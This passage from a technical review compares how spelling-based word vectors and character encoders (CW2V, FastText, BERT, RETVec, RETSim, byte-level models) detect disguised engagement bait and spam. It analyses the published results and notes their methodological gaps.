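| CW2V, dictionary words | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.217 | 1.036 |
| FastText, dictionary words | 0.224 | 0.320 | 0.140 | 0.391 |

CW2V did better than FastText in five of the eight comparisons. Its largest advantage was for neighboring-key changes to Facebook words, where FastText's vectors moved about 15 times as far. CW2V did worse on random spaces in both sets of words and on vowel changes in dictionary words.

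The researchers noted that CW2V handled vowel changes better than FastText when the test words came from the training posts, and argued that this is the typical use. Vowel changes moved CW2V's vectors for dictionary words nearly five times as far as its vectors for Facebook words, while transpositions moved them only a quarter as far. These differences have no obvious explanation. CW2V doesn't store vectors for the words it has seen, so familiarity alone should matter little. The two sets of words may have differed in length, but the study reports neither their lengths nor margins of error for these averages.

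A more serious gap is that the test didn't measure how close the vectors of unrelated words with similar spellings are. A distance of 0.015 between "like" and a typo is helpful only if real words such as "bike" and "live" are much farther from "like". The table treats "lime" as a typo of "like", so CW2V's result improves if the two vectors are close. But "lime" is also a fruit, and with that meaning its vector should be far from "like". CW2V has to use the same vector for both meanings.

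### When a space cuts a word in two

The poor result for random spaces comes from the tokenizer, which turns "sha re" into two words. CW2V can compare only the words it receives. Bhalerao and colleagues averaged the vectors of the pieces and compared the result with the vector of the whole word.

A short piece can't have a high similarity to a long word. If the piece has p letters and the index word has n, their edit distance is at least n − p, so their similarity is at most p / (n − p). If "environment" is an index word, its similarity to itself is 22, and the misspelling "enviroment" still has a similarity of 10 to it. If a space splits the word into "environ" and "ment", the pieces have similarities of only 1.75 and 0.57, or 1.16 on average. "Ment" has a similarity of 4 to "meant", seven times its similarity to "environment".

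FastText handles split words better because many of a word's fragments lie entirely inside one of the pieces. "Environ ment" keeps 24 of the 38 fragments of "environment". This fits the results for dictionary words, where splitting moved FastText's vectors by 39 percent of the distance between random words. With CW2V, the split words were slightly farther from the originals than random words were.

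The researchers expected fake punctuation to have much the same effect, since "shar!e" also becomes two words. They had assigned five of the ten perturbation types to CW2V, so it probably handles two of those five worse than FastText does. They wrote that FastText may be preferable where most alterations split words, but still judged CW2V more robust overall, partly because wrong keys, swapped letters and vowel changes occur more often on their own than random spaces. That is a good argument for using CW2V in a system that handles honest typos, but a weaker one for engagement bait, because a poster who finds that a space evades detection can use one every time.

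Language models can have the opposite weakness to CW2V, which can handle a changed character as long as the word isn't split. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenizers, found that those that keep whole words as single tokens tend to be more vulnerable to spelling errors.

### Whether vectors should follow spelling

Bhalerao and colleagues also tested how closely the distance between two words' vectors follows their edit distance. They used 100 random words from the posts and 100 from the dictionary:

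| Vectors | Facebook words | Dictionary words |
|---|---|---|
| CW2V | 0.718 | 0.772 |
| FastText | 0.005 | 0.046 |

They presented the high correlation as confirmation that small changes to a word change its vector only slightly. But almost no two words in a random sample of 100 are one or two edits apart, so the correlation mostly reflects how the vectors treat words with very different spellings. "Like" is four edits from "share" and six from "comment", so the correlation is higher if the vector for "like" is farther from the vector for "comment" than from the vector for "share". That difference doesn't help a classifier detect bait, since all three words are common in requests for engagement.

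In natural languages, spelling is a very poor guide to meaning. In *Wordform Similarity Increases With Semantic Similarity*, Dautriche, Mahowald and colleagues (2016) studied the 5,000 most frequent words of Wikipedia in each of 100 languages. For pairs of words of the same length, they correlated edit distance with a measure of distance in meaning, based on which articles the words appear in. The correlation was positive in nearly every language but tiny, averaging 0.037 to 0.049 depending on word length. Vectors that represented only meaning should therefore have a correlation close to zero, as FastText's did.

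If the correlations for CW2V are linear, which the study doesn't specify, edit distance accounts for 52 to 60 percent of the variation in its vector distances. The rest has to cover everything CW2V learned from neighboring words, as well as noise. A high correlation shows that CW2V does what its designers intended, but it is also partly a drawback, because spelling differences that have nothing to do with what a post asks for take up much of the vector space.

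When word vectors largely ignore spelling, a typo can change them more than a synonym does. *Prototype Transformer* (2026) compared original and altered sentences using a common model that represents a whole sentence as one vector. Replacing a word with a synonym took about six edits on average and left a cosine similarity of 0.83 to the original. A typo took about one edit but lowered the similarity to 0.78. That model would recognize a reworded request for likes more easily than a misspelled one.

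Plain skip-gram vectors also capture some spelling variants, as Nguyen and Grieve (2020) found in *Do Word Embeddings Capture Spelling Variation?*, but only those that occur in the training text. CW2V's advantage is with new variants, so its sensitivity to spelling is more useful the more often posters invent disguises.

### Proposed changes

Bhalerao and colleagues suggested several improvements but did not test them. The first would add 26 "alphabet words" to the index, from "aaaa" to "zzzz". For a word of at least four letters, the edit distance to "bbbb" is the word's length minus its number of b's, counting at most four b's. "Probable" has two b's and "provable" has one, so their similarities to "bbbb" would be 0.67 and 0.57, and their spelling vectors would no longer be identical.

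A word's similarity to the alphabet words depends on its letter counts and not on letter order, so "like" and its transposition "lkie" would have the same similarity to each of them. The alphabet words would also separate "like" from "lime", which would help tell real words apart but make the vectors somewhat less robust to wrong keys, since "lime" can be a typo for "like". The researchers also considered adding common letter pairs in the same way, such as "efefef". Either addition would increase computation.

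Another proposal would replace str_sim with Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of different letters that occur in both words by the number that occur in either. "Like" and "lkie" would have a similarity of 1, and "like" and "lime" only 0.6, so the disguised spelling would be closer to "like" than "lime" would. But "share", "shear" and "hares" would become indistinguishable, so the researchers suggested a weighted combination of the two measures.

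Cerda and colleagues tested a related measure, the share of three-letter sequences that two entries have in common. On seven tables of real data, it gave better predictions on average than a similarity based on edit distance. They suggested that it worked well because it is zero for many unrelated pairs. Str_sim is never zero, so with 385 index words, the many small values can together outweigh the large one. If a word has a similarity of 4 to one index word and 0.6 to each of the other 384, those 384 account for 90 percent of the vector's squared length. A second word with the same pattern but a different closest index word would have a cosine of 0.93 with the first. Training can cancel much of the effect of these shared small values, but a similarity that is zero for unrelated words would avoid it.

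But three-letter sequences would work poorly for short words. For example, "share" and "sahre" have none in common. The tables contained longer entries, such as company names and descriptions of medical procedures, in which a single error leaves most sequences intact.

Another proposal is to use the most central word in each cluster as its index word, instead of a random one. The most central word is the one with the smallest total distance to the others. Bhalerao and colleagues wrote that this would need an efficient method. An average cluster of 200 words takes 19,900 comparisons, far fewer than the clustering itself, but a few very large clusters could require a lot of computation. A further proposal is to consider meaning when forming the clusters, by including the distance between FastText vectors. Since altered spelling distorts those vectors, the researchers thought they would have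 to restrict the clusters to dictionary words, which would leave out slang and names.

For split words, they suggested combining adjacent words during tokenization, so that the program could treat "sha re" as "share". The program would need a way to decide when to combine words, because "in" and "form" can also appear next to each other in an ordinary sentence without meaning "inform".

Finally, they proposed giving language models continuous vectors based on spelling in place of token numbers. The model in *Kronecker Embeddings* works much like this. It represents each token by a fixed code for its characters and their positions, and multiplies the code by a single learned matrix. On the paper's pairs of clean and misspelled prompts, the model's most likely next token stayed the same in 55.5 percent of cases, compared with 47.3 percent for the ordinary model. Like CW2V, it gives similar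 vectors to words that are spelled alike but differ in meaning, such as "compute" and "commute" or "nation" and "notion". Its later layers can use the rest of the sentence to tell such words apart, but a classifier that averages CW2V vectors has no such step.

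## The test on Facebook engagement-bait posts

CW2V gives a misspelled word nearly the same vector as the original, but it also makes "like" hard to distinguish from "lime". To see the effect in practice, Bhalerao and colleagues trained several classifiers to recognize engagement bait and tested them on disguised Facebook posts. FastText vectors combined with the two repair rules gave the best results. CW2V scored well below this combination on both ordinary and altered text.

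### How the test worked

The researchers used 10,000 labeled public posts in English, half for training the classifiers and half for testing them.

The researchers compared three kinds of classifier. Two average the vectors of a post's words and feed the result to logistic regression, one using CW2V vectors and the other FastText vectors. The third is a fine-tuned BERT, an existing Google model that the researchers trained further on the labeled posts.

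CW2V learned its vectors from 40,000 unlabeled posts, and FastText from only 5,000 or 10,000. The researchers didn't explain this difference or say whether FastText's 10,000 posts were the labeled ones. If they were, FastText learned from the wording of the test posts, though not from their labels. The researchers also trained another version of FastText on 5,000 ordinary and 5,000 altered posts, as a form of adversarial training.

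For the altered test, the researchers disguised all but the shortest words with randomly chosen types of perturbation. Classifiers that used the repair rules applied them to the altered text.

The description does not specify whether the type of alteration was chosen separately for each word or once for the whole post. The rules handle five of the ten types. If the type was chosen for each word, they can repair about half the words, and the chance that they can repair at least one of "please", "like" and "share" in "Please like and share" is seven in eight. If it was chosen once per post, the rules would repair half the posts almost completely and do little for the rest.

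The table shows the average AUC over 100 runs, with ten classifiers trained on each of ten sets of vectors. The last column gives the drop in AUC as a fraction of the original score's margin above 0.5, the score for guessing.

| Classifier | Ordinary text | Altered text | Drop | Share of lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW2V with rules | 0.704 | 0.673 | 0.031 | 15% |
| BERT with rules | 0.714 | 0.649 | 0.065 | 30% |
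| BERT | 0.713 | 0.612 | 0.101 | 47% |
| FastText (5,000 posts) with rules | 0.763 | 0.723 | 0.040 | 15% |
| FastText (5,000 posts) | 0.761 | 0.632 | 0.129 | 49% |
| FastText (10,000 posts) with rules | 0.792 | 0.751 | 0.041 | 14% |
| FastText (10,000 posts) | 0.790 | 0.635 | 0.155 | 53% |
| Adversarially trained FastText with rules | 0.787 | 0.750 | 0.037 | 13% |
| Adversarially trained FastText | 0.786 | 0.649 | 0.137 | 48% |

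### The rules did most of the work

In their abstract, Bhalerao and colleagues reported that their system fell from 0.70 to 0.67, while methods based on character n-grams fell from 0.76 to 0.64 (the corresponding row of their results rounds to 0.63). These figures, which make CW2V look far more robust, are for CW2V with the repair rules and FastText without them.

FastText does better when it is also combined with the rules. It scores 0.723 on altered text when trained on 5,000 posts and 0.751 when trained on 10,000. Both scores are higher than the 0.704 that CW2V reaches on unaltered text. A platform choosing among these classifiers would therefore do best with FastText and the rules, whether or not posters disguise their words.

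Without the rules, the alterations lowered the smaller FastText model's score by 0.129. The rules raised its score on altered text by 0.091, recovering about 70 percent of the loss. They recovered 75 percent for the larger FastText model but only 37 percent for BERT.

The rules cover only half the types but recovered 70 percent, probably because they handle most of the types that leave none of a word's fragments intact. BERT's own tokenizer already removes accents and invisible characters, so the rules had less to repair.

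The rules also did no measurable harm on ordinary text, where each classifier's scores with and without them differed by at most 0.002. Mistakes such as turning "main()" into "maino" were evidently too rare in these posts to noticeably affect the scores.

### What CW2V added

CW2V had the smallest drop, 0.031, but also the lowest starting score. It lost 15 percent of its lead over guessing. With the rules, the smaller FastText model lost about as much and the other two FastText models slightly less. CW2V was clearly more robust than BERT, which lost 30 percent even with the rules.

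The results don't include CW2V without the rules, so it's unclear how much of its robustness comes from the vectors. Without the rules, CW2V would probably do badly on words whose letters are separated by dots. The tokenizer turns "s.h.a.r.e" into five one-letter words, and the similarity formula gives the letter s the same value, 0.25, for "share" as for "like", which has no s. An average of such vectors carries very little information about the original word.

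The rows with rules allow a fairer comparison, since the same disguises remain in the text for every classifier. In those rows, CW2V's drop is 0.006 to 0.010 smaller than FastText's, but its score on ordinary text is 0.059 to 0.088 lower. CW2V would need a much larger advantage on altered text to make up for that.

Bhalerao and colleagues suggested that FastText did best because it learns more parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and so retains more information. This is plausible, especially since CW2V did worse despite training on four to eight times as many posts.

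But the number of parameters can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also tried CW2V vectors with 300 numbers instead of 200, which increases the number of parameters by half, and context windows of three words instead of two. Neither change affected the score nearly as much as changing the number of index words did. The spelling vector fed into the network may therefore be what limits the score, rather than the size of the word vector the network produces.

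### Adversarial training and BERT

Adversarial training helped little. Without the rules, it raised FastText's score on altered text from 0.635 to 0.649, and with them it made almost no difference (0.750 against 0.751). Bhalerao and colleagues had cited earlier research in which training on altered text failed because text can be altered in too many ways.

The classifier's training data may be another reason. They described using altered posts to train the word vectors but didn't mention using them to train the classifier. If the classifier was trained only on ordinary posts, it couldn't have learned what disguised bait looks like. In the part-of-speech test by Edizel and colleagues, by far the largest gain came from including misspellings when training the network that used the vectors.

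Training FastText on more ordinary text did little for its performance on altered text either. Doubling the number of posts from 5,000 to 10,000 raised its score by 0.029 on ordinary text but by only 0.003 on altered text. With the rules, the gain on altered text was 0.028. The extra posts apparently improved how FastText handled words it could recognize, which helped with altered text only after the rules had made the disguised words recognizable.

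BERT's low scores are surprising because it clearly beat FastText on the unaltered film reviews used by Chen and colleagues. Here, FastText did better even on ordinary text. Bhalerao and colleagues didn't report their fine-tuning settings, such as how many times BERT went through the training posts. These choices can matter a lot with only 5,000 posts, and perhaps few examples of bait among them, so the result is weak evidence that word averages are better than BERT for this task. Bhalerao and colleagues also discussed the closest competitors, Misspelling Oblivious Embeddings and the clusters of Jones and colleagues, but didn't test them.

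### How reliable the scores are

The study's averages have margins of 0.002 to 0.004 for FastText, 0.011 to 0.012 for CW2V, and 0.009 to 0.016 for BERT. CW2V may vary more because its index words are chosen at random, although the researchers didn't say whether they chose new ones for each run. They also didn't define the margin. If it describes the uncertainty of the average, CW2V's drop is not meaningfully smaller than FastText's. FastText's higher scores with the rules are well outside the margins.

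Repeating the training also can't reveal how much the scores depend on which posts happened to be in the test. That depends mainly on how many of the 5,000 were bait, which the study doesn't report. A standard approximation for an AUC of 0.673 gives these standard errors, a measure of how far the score would typically shift with a different sample:

| Share of bait in the test | Bait posts | Standard error of the AUC |
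|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,500 | 0.008 |
| 10% | 500 | 0.014 |
| 2% | 100 | 0.030 |

If only 2 percent of the posts were bait, the sampling uncertainty would be about as large as CW2V's drop. Comparisons between classifiers would be more reliable than the individual scores if all the classifiers were tested on the same posts.

It is also unclear how often the annotators disagreed, or whether they followed Meta's exemptions for fundraising and missing people. The researchers defined bait simply as content asking for likes, comments and so on. An annotator who applied this definition literally would label an appeal for a missing child as bait, and the classifier would learn to flag such appeals.

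A more basic problem is that the researchers altered ordinary posts as well as bait. On a real platform, people writing ordinary posts have no reason to put dots between letters. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't change if disguises lower all scores alike. In the first section's example, the two bait posts scored 0.73 and 0.40 and the two ordinary posts scored 0.15 and 0.55, for an AUC of 0.75. Halving all four scores leaves the AUC at 0.75, but halving only the bait scores reduces it to 0.5.

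The test may therefore understate how much disguises help a poster. It may also overstate this benefit, because a platform could treat the disguise itself as a warning sign, for example by counting invisible characters. That would not work in the Facebook test because the ordinary posts also contained invisible characters.

Finally, the study does not report separate results for each of the ten types of perturbation. The average over all ten reflects performance against a poster who picks among them at random, but the classifier's score on the most effective type could be far lower.

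### What the scores would mean on a feed

An AUC of 0.673 is hard to picture. To translate it into numbers of posts, one has to make assumptions about how the scores are distributed, so the following figures are an illustration and not results from the study. Suppose that the scores of bait posts and of ordinary posts both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with the same spread but different averages. If the platform sets its threshold so that it flags 10 percent of ordinary posts, the share of bait it catches is

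Φ(√2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC) − 1.28),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function. The term √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC) is the distance between the two averages, in units of the spread. The number 1.28 is how far the threshold has to lie above the average ordinary post to flag only a tenth of them. For a false positive rate of 1 percent, it becomes 2.33.

For an AUC of 0.673, the averages are 0.63 units apart. The threshold is then 0.65 units above the average bait post, so about 26 percent of bait posts score above it. The table shows the same calculation for four results from the study, assuming a million posts, of which 20,000 (2 percent) are bait.

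| Classifier and text | AUC | Bait caught at 10% false positives | Bait caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastText (10,000 posts), altered | 0.635 | 21% (4,300 posts) | 3% (700 posts) |
| CW2V with rules, altered | 0.673 | 26% (5,200 posts) | 5% (900 posts) |
| FastText (10,000 posts) with rules, altered | 0.751 | 37% (7,500 posts) | 9% (1,700 posts) |
| FastText (10,000 posts), ordinary | 0.790 | 44% (8,900 posts) | 12% (2,400 posts) |

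At the looser threshold, each classifier also flags 98,000 ordinary posts. About 95 percent of the posts CW2V flags would be ordinary. This is better than chance, since flagging a tenth of all posts at random would catch 2,000 bait posts, but not nearly good enough to demote posts automatically. At the stricter threshold, each classifier wrongly flags 9,800 posts, and even FastText on ordinary text flags about four ordinary posts for every bait post.

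The hypothetical filter in the first section, which caught 80 percent of bait with a false positive rate of 2 percent, would need an AUC of about 0.98 under the same assumptions. No classifier in the study comes close to that, even on ordinary text.

The assumed 2 percent is a rough guess. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* found that explicit requests for likes, follows or subscriptions made up about 1.5 percent of posts from accounts offered for sale, which may post more bait than other accounts.

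A platform can also do better than these classifiers by using signals besides the text and by labeling more examples. Based on Silverman and Huang's account, Facebook had at least twenty times as many labeled posts for its 2017 system as the later study used. A text score too weak to justify demotion by itself can still be useful as one of many inputs.

Demotion can hurt people with good intentions. Watti, Millner and colleagues (2023), in *How to Avoid Lower Priority for Smoking Cessation Support Content on Facebook*, compared 791 posts published over three years to help people quit smoking. Posts that used engagement bait reached significantly fewer of the page's fans than ordinary posts. This fits with Facebook demoting them, although the posts may have differed in other ways. Posts that used other techniques to involve readers got more clicks and fewer negative reactions than ordinary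 posts, so health campaigns may have alternatives to asking for likes.

### Other attempts to detect bait

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the Facebook test. The study appeared at a 2022 workshop on artificial intelligence for cyber security, according to Bhalerao's website. The paper doesn't mention a public release of the labeled posts. Later research has addressed related problems, but no published detector seems to have been tested on engagement bait with altered spelling.

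The closest comparison is a system for short videos about personal finance on the Chinese platforms Douyin and Kuaishou, where requests to like or follow can be the first step of a fraud. Yu (2026), in *Complementing Text Based Moderation with Multimodal Grounding*, collected 2,419 videos containing 3,194 prompts. Simple requests for likes, shares, follows and similar actions made up 62 percent of the prompts in the test videos. The rest were requests for comments or private messages, invitations to chat groups, and directions to links or apps.

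About half of the test prompts had no telltale words in the on-screen text. For example, a presenter might point at the like button, or a QR code might appear for less than a second. The existing moderation system, which transcribed the on-screen text and passed it to a language model, detected almost none of these prompts. This was nearly inevitable, because Yu defined this group as prompts without the words such a system needs. Adding a model that also processes the video frames raised the share detected to between 42 and 60 percent, depending on how Yu trained it.

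The improvement came with a lower F1 score. Averaged over the four kinds of prompt, it was about 46 percent for both versions of the new system and 54.9 percent for the text system. Judging by the counts, every video contained at least one prompt, so the test reveals little about how often either system would flag a harmless video. A poster who wants to keep the word "share" away from a text classifier can point at the button instead of misspelling the word.

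*From Detection to Characterization* has a much larger set of labeled posts, but the labels are for rage bait. A language model, GPT-5.4 mini, classified 4.11 percent of 20,000 randomly chosen popular posts as rage bait. The researchers then trained a first detector to find more candidates and had the language model label those too. The resulting dataset has 18,558 posts, half of them rage bait. The final detector, which combines the votes of three models, was right about 84 percent of the time on a balanced test.

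The study illustrates how strongly such results depend on the choice of ordinary posts. Based on the reported figures, the detector wrongly flagged about 18 percent of the ordinary posts in the test. But when the researchers ran it on 17.4 million posts, it flagged only 6.4 percent of them, so its false positive rate there must have been much lower. This is probably because about half of the ordinary posts available for the test were ones that the first detector had mistaken for likely rage bait, so they were unusually hard to classify.

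Two crowd workers who judged whether 200 posts were rage bait agreed on 78.5 percent of them. Their disagreement on the rest limits how well any detector can score against their judgments. Annotators would probably agree more often on engagement bait, because an explicit "like this post" is less open to interpretation than an intention to make readers angry.

The study of accounts for sale identified engagement bait without training a detector. A program grouped the posts into 86 clusters by meaning, and the researchers read 25 posts from each cluster to decide what it contained. Just over a third of the posts they counted as engagement bait were in clusters of greetings and motivational phrases. A post that only wishes everyone a good morning may attract likes, but it doesn't ask for them, so it wouldn't count as bait under Meta's guideline.

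Platforms have continued to build their own detectors without publishing comparable tests. PYMNTS's *LinkedIn Is Done Hosting Content Nobody Wrote* describes measures LinkedIn announced in 2026 against generic AI-written posts and phrases such as "Tag a friend who needs this". Entrepreneur's *LinkedIn Is Fighting Back Against AI Slop* reports that the company probably won't remove the posts it flags but may limit their distribution. LinkedIn reported that its system correctly flagged 94 percent of generic AI-written content in early tests, but gave no such figure for engagement bait. PYMNTS noted that the company had not released data on false positives.

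## A character encoder trained on typos, and its use in Gmail

Google has tried spelling-based word vectors in Gmail's spam filter. *RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presented a small neural network that turns any string of characters into a vector. The network learned how much a misspelling matters from about 1.9 billion correct and altered words, whereas CW2V calculates this with a fixed formula.

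### Sixteen characters in binary

RETVec splits a text into words and takes up to 16 characters from each. It replaces every character with its Unicode number, written as 24 binary digits. The letter a, for example, is number 97, or 1100001 in binary, and zeros fill the other 17 places. Each word becomes 16 × 24 = 384 zeros and ones. RETVec has no vocabulary, so it can encode any word this way.

Many disguises of a word change only a few of its 384 digits. The table shows how many change for "share", assuming that zeros fill the unused places at the end of a word.

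| Change | Result | Digits that differ |
|---|---|---|
| Swap two letters | sahre | 4 |
| Use a Cyrillic а | shаre | 4 |
| Use capitals | SHARE | 5 |
| Write another word | shame | 5 |
| Leave out a letter | shre | 11 |

Leaving out a letter changes the most digits because every later letter moves up one place. The number of differing digits is also a poor measure of how alike two words are, since "shame" differs from "share" in fewer digits than the misspelling "shre" does.

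A small network with about 230,000 adjustable numbers therefore processes the digits further and produces a vector of 256 numbers. In the same tests, a word-piece table for SentencePiece, a widely used subword tokenizer, had 8 million adjustable numbers.

More than 95 percent of the words in the training collection had fewer than 16 characters, and raising RETVec's 16-character limit didn't improve accuracy. But a poster can deliberately exceed the limit by putting an invisible character between each pair of letters. Written this way, "engagement" has 19 characters, and RETVec would use only the first 16, which contain the letters "engageme".

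### Pulling two spellings together

Bursztein and colleagues built the training data from 88.8 million different words in 157 languages and 8.88 million random strings. They made 20 versions of each word and string, 16 of them altered, using 22 kinds of typo. One kind deletes characters, two reorder them, eight substitute others (such as neighboring keys or look-alikes), and eleven insert something (such as a repeated letter, punctuation or an emoji). MOE's pairs of misspelled and correct words, by contrast, contained only letter substitutions.

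The program altered at most a quarter of a word's characters. That allows one typo in "share", so "s.h.a.r.e", with its four dots, is altered far more heavily than any word in the training data.

Each training step used a batch of 1,024 strings, with two versions of every word in it. The network adjusted its numbers to reduce a quantity called the Multi-Similarity Loss. For a string i, the loss is

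(1/α) · log(1 + Σ e^(−α(S_ik − λ))) + (1/β) · log(1 + Σ e^(β(S_ij − λ))),

where S is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The first sum runs over other versions k of the same word, and the second over strings j that come from different words. The researchers set α to 4, β to 40 and λ to 0.5.

If "share" and "sahre" have a similarity of 0.3, the first term is 0.29, and it falls to 0.05 if training raises the similarity to 0.9. For an unrelated word, a similarity of 0.3 adds almost nothing to the second term, while 0.7 adds 0.20. Training therefore keeps pulling versions of a word together, but pushes different words apart only when their vectors are already quite similar.

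Similar words such as "like" and "lime" probably never appeared in the same training batch. Each batch holds 512 of almost 98 million words and strings. If the program drew them at random, the chance that these two shared a batch at any point in 500,000 training steps was about one in 70,000. The network can separate them only by applying what it learned from other words, but some of the typos it was trained on turn one real word into another.

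This pull-and-push training can matter more than a model's design. Tao and colleagues compared eight text encoders that at first degraded at different rates as noise increased. After a short period of this training, all eight degraded along nearly the same curve.

### Clean text and random typos

Bursztein and colleagues trained three types of neural network from scratch on four classification tasks, changing only the method that turned text into numbers. The table shows the three networks' average accuracy on unaltered text, in percent. The word table had 32,000 entries.

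| Task | RETVec | Word table | SentencePiece | FastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of English news items | 92.4 | 91.9 | 91.7 | 92.8 |
| Positive or negative English reviews | 93.6 | 93.3 | 92.8 | 94.0 |
| Positive or negative reviews in 6 languages | 92.8 | 92.8 | 89.6 | 86.0 |
| Purpose of short requests in 51 languages | 73.0 | 70.4 | 68.9 | 16.7 |
| Average | 88.0 | 87.1 | 85.8 | 72.4 |

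FastText had the lowest average only because of the multilingual tasks. The researchers suspected that its vectors for different languages don't work well together in one model. On both English tasks it scored slightly higher than RETVec, so a platform that handles only English posts would gain nothing on clean text by switching to RETVec.

They then added random typos to the test texts. These are the results for the news items, again in percent:

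| Words with a typo | RETVec | Binary digits only | FastText | Word table | SentencePiece |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6 | 91.0 | 92.8 | 92.0 | 91.8 |
| 20% | 91.6 | 89.6 | 91.6 | 91.0 | 89.9 |
| 50% | 89.9 | 85.5 | 87.8 | 86.8 | 82.8 |
| All | 81.2 | 68.5 | 59.7 | 49.1 | 51.5 |

RETVec and FastText did equally well when every fifth word had a typo, which is more typos than most people make. RETVec did better when most words had a typo, as in the Facebook test. Deletions hurt RETVec more than any other kind of typo, which fits the digit counts for "shre". The trained network helped most with insertions and swapped letters.

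### Attacks that choose their edits

Bursztein and colleagues also ran three attack programs on 1,000 news items. Each program looks for character edits that make the classifier choose the wrong topic. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of a small BERT model.

| Input method | Before attack | TextBugger | DeepWordBug | Attack by Pruthi and colleagues | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
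| RETVec | 93.7 | 30.1 | 40.5 | 84.6 | 51.7 |
| Binary digits only | 93.0 | 30.8 | 38.9 | 82.2 | 50.6 |
| FastText | 92.6 | 22.9 | 18.1 | 80.5 | 40.5 |
| SentencePiece | 89.8 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 70.8 | 25.8 |

RETVec did best on average, but the average includes one mild attack. TextBugger still made the RETVec classifier wrong on seven items in ten.

The binary digits alone reached 50.6 percent, so the encoding supplied nearly all the gain over SentencePiece, and the trained network added only about one point. BERT can apparently learn for itself which digits matter. This didn't hold for a convolutional network, a simpler design that detects short local patterns. With that network, the digits alone averaged 42.5 percent under attack, slightly below an ordinary subword tokenizer at 43.1, and the trained network raised the average to 52.2.

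The third design, a recurrent network, has the same published results for TextBugger as for DeepWordBug with each of the six input methods. This is probably a copying error, so these results don't help settle the matter.

### What changed in Gmail

For a more practical test, Bursztein and colleagues replaced SentencePiece with RETVec in a version of a model from Google's spam filter, leaving everything else the same. They set the threshold so that 0.80 percent of legitimate emails were wrongly flagged. Recall, the share of spam that the filter catches, rose by about 0.51 percentage points.

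The new version caught 38 percent of the spam that the old version had missed, or 0.51 percent of all spam. The old version must therefore have missed about 0.51 / 0.38 = 1.34 percent of spam, or 134 emails in 10,000, and the new one about 83. The model also responded 30 percent faster.

In a blog post in November 2023, Google reported that it had put RETVec into Gmail's spam classifier. It described the 38 percent as an improvement in the "spam detection rate". A filter that already catches almost 99 percent of spam can't catch 38 percent more, so the figure presumably refers to missed spam here too. Google also reported that false positives had fallen by 19.4 percent and the model's use of TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips, by 83 percent. Part of the drop in TPU use came from shrinking the rest of the model, which RETVec made possible without loss of performance.

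Android Central's *Gmail is now much better at detecting spam following major upgrade* reports that missed spam fell by nearly 18 percent. This may differ from the 38 percent in Google's earlier test because the filters used different thresholds. The earlier test held false positives constant, so the whole improvement went into catching more spam. A slightly higher threshold would split the improvement between catching more spam and raising fewer false alarms, and Gmail's 18 percent drop in missed spam and 19.4 percent drop in false positives look like the result of such a split.

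This is much better evidence than a laboratory attack, because real spammers wrote the emails and had a strong incentive to get past the filter. It is weaker evidence about engagement bait, because bait posts are often much shorter than spam emails. Once a poster has disguised three of the four words in "Please like and share", a classifier has few other clues.

### Spelling without meaning

RETVec was trained on isolated words, so its vectors for "share" and "repost" are no closer than those for any other two words with such different spellings. A classifier has to learn from labeled examples that both can be requests, whereas fastText learns some of this from unlabeled text. The smallest training set in the tests that compared RETVec with fastText had 120,000 texts, while the Facebook study used 5,000 posts. With so few labels, fastText might well do better than RETVec, but the Facebook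 study couldn't test this because it appeared before RETVec.

Spaces inserted within words also remain a problem for RETVec, which turns "sha re" into one vector for "sha" and another for "re". None of the 22 kinds of typo used to train it is meant to split a word. A classifier that uses word order may learn to recognize such pairs, but only if its own training texts contain them.

RETVec is also hard to use to generate text. A language model normally picks its next token from a numbered list, and RETVec has no such list. Bursztein and colleagues tried to turn its vectors back into words, for instance one character at a time, but the results were inconclusive. This doesn't matter for a spam filter, but it helps explain why RETVec hasn't replaced the tokenizers in large language models.

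### Finding disguised copies

A filter can also look for copies of known bait posts. Zhang, Vallis and colleagues (2023), in *RETSim*, used RETVec's binary encoding for this purpose. RETSim encodes up to 512 characters at a time, including spaces, instead of splitting the text into words. It therefore handles a space inside "share" like any other inserted character. A network with 536,000 adjustable numbers then turns the encoded characters into one vector of 256 numbers.

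RETSim was trained much like RETVec, but on text with altered words and whole sentences as well as altered characters. In a test covering 41 languages, with 10,000 candidates per language, RETSim ranked the original of an altered text first in 97.7 percent of cases. MinHash, the standard method for finding near-copies, did so in 53.8 percent. MinHash compares sequences of words, so a few typos can eliminate most of the matches.

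Zhang and colleagues also tested RETSim on 5,252 emails from 196 spam campaigns, all of which had got past a spam classifier. The spammers had used look-alike and invisible characters and random words from other languages. RETSim's groupings of the emails scored 0.949, where 1 means perfect agreement with human reviewers' groupings, compared with 0.903 for a neural model that compares texts by meaning. In December 2022, Google had made RETSim its main tool for finding near-copies, although it took 46 times as long as MinHash on ordinary processors.

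Much engagement bait consists of copied posts, so a platform could label one post as bait and use RETSim to find its disguised copies. But RETSim can't find bait with new wording.

### Models that read bytes

Other researchers have built language models without a tokenizer. A byte-level model reads one byte for an ordinary Latin letter and two for a Cyrillic one. A typo changes a few of these bytes instead of making a tokenizer split the word into unfamiliar pieces.

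*TokSuite* isolates the effect of this choice by comparing 14 models that differ only in their tokenizers. On English questions with spelling and grammar mistakes, the byte-level model lost 4 percent of its accuracy, while the average model lost 11 percent. With noise such as typos, look-alikes and stray spaces, the byte-level model lost 14 percent and the average model 15 percent. With decorative Unicode letters, both lost 53 percent, because a bold "a" and a plain "a" have no bytes in common. One model lost only 11 percent on these because its tokenizer first applied NFKC normalization, so repair rules are still useful for models that read bytes.

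H-Net, a byte-level model that learns to group bytes into larger units, appeared to do much better under noise. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025) tested it on HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses the most plausible of four endings to a passage, so guessing yields 25 percent. Across five kinds of altered text, H-Net averaged 38.6 percent accuracy, while a comparable model with a tokenizer averaged 32.3 percent.

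| Alteration | Tokenizer | H-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Letters separated by spaces | 31.6% | 30.9% |
| Missing letters | 30.7% | 32.7% |
| Random capitals | 28.0% | 39.2% |
| Repeated letters | 28.5% | 31.2% |
| All capitals | 43.0% | 58.4% |

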